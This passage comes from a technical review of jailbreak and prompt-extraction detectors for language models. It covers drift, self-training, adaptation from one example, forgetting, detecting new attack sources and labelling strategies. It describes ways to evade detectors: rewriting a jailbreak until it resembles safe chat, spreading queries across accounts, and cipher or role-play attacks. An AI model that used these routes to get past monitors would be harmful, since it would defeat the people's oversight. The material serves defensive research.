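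An attacker who learns from each failure should do better still. Fomin states that a small gap between cross-validation and held-out results wouldn't make a classifier safe against such an attacker, and cites a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues. That paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, describes adaptive attacks that got past twelve recent defences. The detectors in MOOD are vulnerable to this approach because they give better scores to text that resembles ordinary safe conversations, so an attacker could keep rewriting a jailbreak until it reads like one.

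In a separate test by Nayan and colleagues, two of the attack tools adjusted their queries in response to the model's answers, or to a refusal when AdvGuard blocked a query. They recovered the exact system prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. But the tools were built to extract prompts, not to avoid a detector that looks for similar queries. An attacker who knew how AdvGuard worked could vary the queries more or spread them over several accounts. The study does not consider attacks that use several accounts.

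## How can a detector keep up as attacks change?

The traffic a detector receives can change in three ways. Unsafe cases can become more or less common, attackers can switch between known families of attacks, and they can invent a new family. A developer can respond to a change in prevalence by moving the threshold, and to a change in the mix of known families by reweighting the training data, but a new family requires new examples.

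Suppose attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, with every kind growing in proportion. Each conversation's odds of being unsafe rise about tenfold, and the prior-odds correction described earlier gives the new probabilities. The detector ranks conversations as well as before, so it needs a lower threshold on its raw score but no retraining.

Now suppose prevalence stays the same but the mix of attacks changes. A detector catches 95% of attacks in its largest family and 50% in the others. If the largest family makes up 80% of attacks, overall recall is 86%. If its share falls to 20%, recall drops to 59%, even though the detector hasn't changed. A lower threshold would recover some of that recall but cause more false alarms. Retraining with more weight on the families that are now common may improve how the detector ranks them, as long as there are enough examples to learn from.

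A new family of attacks has no examples to reweight, and it is hard to notice because attacks the detector doesn't recognise barely change how many inputs it flags.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a fixed detector goes out of date. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from between February and December 2023. The jailbreaks are limited to human-written ones that fit in one message and work with any harmful request.

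The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks using 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, they drew ten templates, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and added a different harmful request to each. Most of the other jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the benign queries come from the logs of a public chatbot.

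The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the first detector, using a month of data labelled by people. Each week after that, the current detector labelled all the new prompts. The researchers added these prompts to the training set, treating the labels as correct, and retrained the detector. They compared this method with never retraining the detector and with retraining it each week on the true labels.

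| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives | Missed in the last month, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | Not reported |

At the stricter threshold, the fixed detector missed 42 jailbreaks in a thousand, while the updated one missed 3 even though it used no human labels after the first month. This worked because the attacks changed slowly. Each JailbreakChat template appears about 39 times on average, so much of the change is in which known templates are popular. If a new template is similar enough to an older one for the detector to catch it, retraining makes the detector more confident about that template the following week.

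The method is less reliable when the initial detector is weaker. With only one week of human labels, weekly retraining cut misses from 4.5% to 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. Retraining every two months on the detector's own labels did not help, while retraining that often on true labels cut misses to 0.4%. Self-training can also make a detector worse. In a version that trained only a final layer on top of a frozen language model, misses rose from 3.6% to 4.4% at a 1% false-positive rate.

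Self-training has a weakness, because any attack the detector misses enters the training set labeled "safe". Piet and colleagues tested their updated detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two kinds of automatically generated attack that were missing from the dataset. Among prompts that drew a harmful response, it caught 14% of the GCG attacks and 10% of the AutoDAN attacks. If such attacks became common, self-training would probably teach the detector to let them through.

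For this case, the researchers built a second system that looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. It starts with prompts whose responses a moderation service has marked as harmful. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, and the system replaces it with ten other harmful requests. If a test model's answers cover at least five types of harm, the rest of the prompt is probably a reusable jailbreak. Of the attacks that drew a harmful response, this system caught 79% of the GCG ones and 51% of the AutoDAN ones. Its false-positive rate on the benign queries was about 1%, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, not to label training data automatically.

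### Adapting from one example

Once someone has found a new attack, a language model can write similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six attack strategies on the models of the time. They assumed the developer had seen one successful jailbreak from each strategy. A language model summarised each strategy and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the results and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then reset its threshold so that the refusal rate on the training data stayed the same as before.

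Averaged over three target models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants the guard hadn't seen. These variants were versions of the same six strategies. For example, the training attacks in the cipher family used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, while the unseen ones used Morse code. The results show that a guard can learn to recognize a whole strategy from one example, but they don't show that it can recognize a strategy outside those six.

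Generating new examples helped much more than repeating existing ones. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues varied the number of generated attacks and repeated examples to keep the training set the same size. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the set contained only the observed jailbreaks, repeated many times, and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. Generating variants is therefore a promising alternative to oversampling for an attack family with ten examples.

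Some of the generated attacks didn't ask for anything harmful. One was meant to ask for bomb-making instructions but asked how to build a community warning device from household items. A guard trained on such prompts with an "unsafe" label learns to refuse harmless requests. The refusal rate on ordinary queries rose only slightly, but those queries came from the same source as the harmless training prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the result look better.

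Rapid response also lets the first attacks through. That may be acceptable if each successful attack does little harm or if an attacker needs many exchanges to do damage, but adapting afterwards is too late if a single answer could enable a catastrophe.

### Forgetting after an update

Training a classifier on new attacks can make it worse at what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tries to limit this in a small guard model based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. The guard first learned from about 19,000 short safe and unsafe prompts. In use, it measures each new prompt's Mahalanobis distance, described earlier, from the safe and the unsafe training prompts. If a prompt is unusually far from both, the system treats it as a new attack and trains the guard on it. The update uses LoRA, which changes only a small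 set of added parameters.

The researchers tested ten jailbreak techniques, including ciphers, Zulu translations and role-play. The detector flagged about 95% of the attacks as unfamiliar. For each technique, they then trained the guard on around 50 of these attacks, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard.

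To measure forgetting, they also tested each updated model on 954 prompts like the original training data.

| Updated model | Median F1 on old data |
|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard, with LoRA | 85% |
| AdaptiveGuard, with all parameters updated | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, with LoRA | 80% |

AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the old data moved by at most 0.4 points during the LoRA updates, but F1 is a weak check for false alarms here. The old test set has 640 unsafe prompts and only 314 safe ones, so a model that flagged everything would still have an F1 of about 80%. The version with all parameters updated caught every new attack, so it may have learned to flag almost everything. This could easily happen because the updates used only attacks. Even with an F1 of 85%, the guard would be flagging about 30% of the safe prompts if its precision and recall were equal.

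In the main test, Yang and colleagues also restarted from the original model for each technique. In a further test, they updated one model on all ten techniques in turn, and it caught 100% of the attacks. They concluded that the model could still detect the earlier techniques, but they scored each technique just after the model had trained on it. To show this, they would have to repeat all ten tests after the last update and also test the model on safe prompts.

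The detector marked about 3.5% of familiar prompts as new attacks, as calculated from its published precision and recall. If 0.1% of live traffic were attacks, it would mark roughly 36 harmless prompts for each attack, and it would train on all of them as unsafe unless someone checked the labels. The experiment avoided this by updating only on real jailbreaks.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into each update. Piet and colleagues retrained on all the data collected so far, which takes more compute as the dataset grows. Peng and colleagues included harmless prompts, which protects against the guard gradually flagging more prompts overall, but their main tests don't show whether it still caught the unsafe prompts it had caught before.

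Another option is to leave the model unchanged. *LiSA* (2026) argues that repeated retraining is often impractical because failures are rare and developers learn about them from occasional user reports. It proposes turning those reports into reusable rules for a fixed guard. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stores attacks in a searchable memory. Earlier memory systems often refused harmless requests that resembled a stored attack. To avoid this, each MEMBRANE entry pairs the conditions for blocking a request with the conditions for allowing a similar harmless one. Choi and colleagues report that MEMBRANE had the highest F1 of the systems they compared on all six jailbreak attacks they tested. Adding an entry can't overwrite what the model learned in training, but the system still depends on finding the right entry for each new request.

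### Noticing a new source of attacks

A single unusual prompt is weak evidence of a new attack family, but a series of them is stronger. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in Persist-3, a system that monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no known source explains them. A source here is one attack method used against one language model.

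The system first compares each prompt with every known source, using the language model's internal activations and a squared Mahalanobis distance. To turn the distance into a p-value, it counts how many of $n_k$ stored prompts from source $k$ are at least as far from the centre of that source:

$$p_k = \frac{1 + \text{number at least as far}}{n_k + 1}.$$

If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, the p-value is 5 / 100 = 0.05. The evidence against that source is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0. For a prompt that comes from the source, the evidence averages about 1.

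Persist-3 then averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts and takes the smallest of these averages. It raises an alarm if that minimum stays at or above a threshold (2.56 in the main test) for three consecutive prompts. The table illustrates this with two known sources and invented values.

| Last ten prompts | Evidence against role-play | Evidence against cipher | Minimum |
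|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Cipher | 4.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Half role-play, half cipher | 2.6 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| New technique | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Taking the minimum prevents an alarm when attackers switch from one known source to another, a change that requires reweighting at most. Just after a switch, though, neither source fits all ten prompts, and the minimum can approach or cross the threshold. Requiring three crossings in a row removes many brief false alarms.

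Qian and colleagues tested the system on eleven attacks, treating each in turn as unknown. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown attack halfway through. Persist-3 detected the new attack in 45.8% of streams (confidence interval 34% to 63%). SR-DKW, a comparison method that uses the stream's whole history, detected it in 64.8% (49% to 79%). The intervals are wide because there were only eleven attacks to hold out.

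SR-DKW keeps a running total $R_t$, which it updates with the largest p-value across sources, $\tilde p_t$, after a small upward correction:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\big(1 + \lambda(1 - 2\tilde p_t)\big).$$

The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and every prompt has a $\tilde p_t$ of 0.4, the total grows by about 10% per prompt and reaches roughly 1,280 after 50 prompts. A p-value of 0.4 gives evidence of only 0.9 in Persist-3, so the same stream would never raise an alarm there. Using the whole history helps because many weak signals can add up. When Qian and colleagues limited SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%.

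The disadvantage is that old evidence stays in the total after attackers change methods. Persist-3's decision depends on only the last 12 prompts, so a previous source stops affecting it after 12 new prompts. This makes its behaviour easier to predict, but it didn't produce fewer false alarms in the test. Neither method raised an alarm on streams from a single known source. On switches between known sources, Persist-3 raised an alarm 0.6% of the time, compared with 0.3% for SR-DKW. The evidence therefore favours using the whole history for long campaigns.

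Both methods are worst at detecting new attacks that resemble a known one. Across the eleven attack methods, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known source.

An alarm can also trigger stricter checks on all later prompts in the stream. In a replay of stored attacks, the guard Prompt Guard 2 intercepted 30.4% of successful attacks without this step. The stricter checks raised that share to 37.4% with Persist-3 and 40.0% with SR-DKW. These figures assume that the stricter checks always prevent a harmful response.

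The test streams contained only attack prompts. In live traffic with 0.1% attacks, almost every set of ten prompts would contain no attacks. Harmless prompts may look unlike every known attack, so Persist-3 could raise constant false alarms. A company could run Persist-3 only on prompts that its classifier flags, but then attacks that the classifier misses would never reach Persist-3.

### Which conversations should people label?

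A company that labels only flagged conversations also never sees the attacks its classifier misses. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 unsafe ones, 950 from known attack families and 50 from a new one. The classifier flags 90% of the known attacks, 2% of the new ones, and 1% of the safe conversations.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, known families | 950 | 855 | 95 |
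| Unsafe, new family | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| Safe | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

If annotators read every flagged conversation, they find 855 known attacks and one new one. The new family makes up 5% of the attacks but about 0.1% of the unsafe examples for the next round of training. The classifier also seems to have perfect recall, because it flagged every unsafe case they found, but its true recall is about 86%.

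Active learning, described earlier, can miss the same attacks. Piet and colleagues found that retraining only on the most uncertain half of each week's data raised misses from 0.2% to 2.2% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly worse than never retraining. However, their detector labeled the data itself, and human labels for the same cases might have helped.

A random sample corrects the bias because every conversation has a known chance of selection, whatever its score. If annotators read all flagged conversations and 1% of the others, each missed attack they find represents about 100. In general, if conversation $i$ had a probability $q_i$ of selection and $y_i$ is 1 when it is unsafe, an unbiased estimate of the number of unsafe conversations is

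$$\hat N = \sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}.$$

This works as long as every conversation has some chance of being selected. Developers can therefore sample some groups, such as conversations with unusual wording, more heavily and still get an unbiased estimate.

Finding unsafe cases by random sampling is slow when they are rare. At 0.1% prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains one unsafe case on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. In the example, only about 5% of these samples would include an attack from the new family. At one minute per conversation, labeling 1,000 conversations takes about 17 hours, and finding 100 unsafe cases would take about 1,700 hours.

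Finding no unsafe conversations in a sample is also weak evidence that the detector works. If annotators read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing unsafe, up to 0.3% of unflagged traffic could still be unsafe at 95% confidence. That is three times the prevalence, so the detector could be missing every attack. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 labeled conversations, none of them unsafe.

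A slower but more accurate model can screen random conversations so that annotators read only the ones it flags. Suppose it screens 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are unsafe, and flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 1% of the safe ones. Annotators then read about 1,090 conversations and find 90 unsafe ones. If they labeled 1,000 random conversations instead, they would expect to find one.

The screening model can have the same blind spots as the classifier. The five guards that Feng and colleagues trained mostly shared theirs. Piet and colleagues avoided using their own detector to select prompts for the second system, because it would have excluded the attacks it missed. A company that screens its traffic with a model can also have people label a small random sample of what the model passes. One missed attack is not enough to estimate a rate, but it could be the single example that Peng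 and colleagues' method needs.
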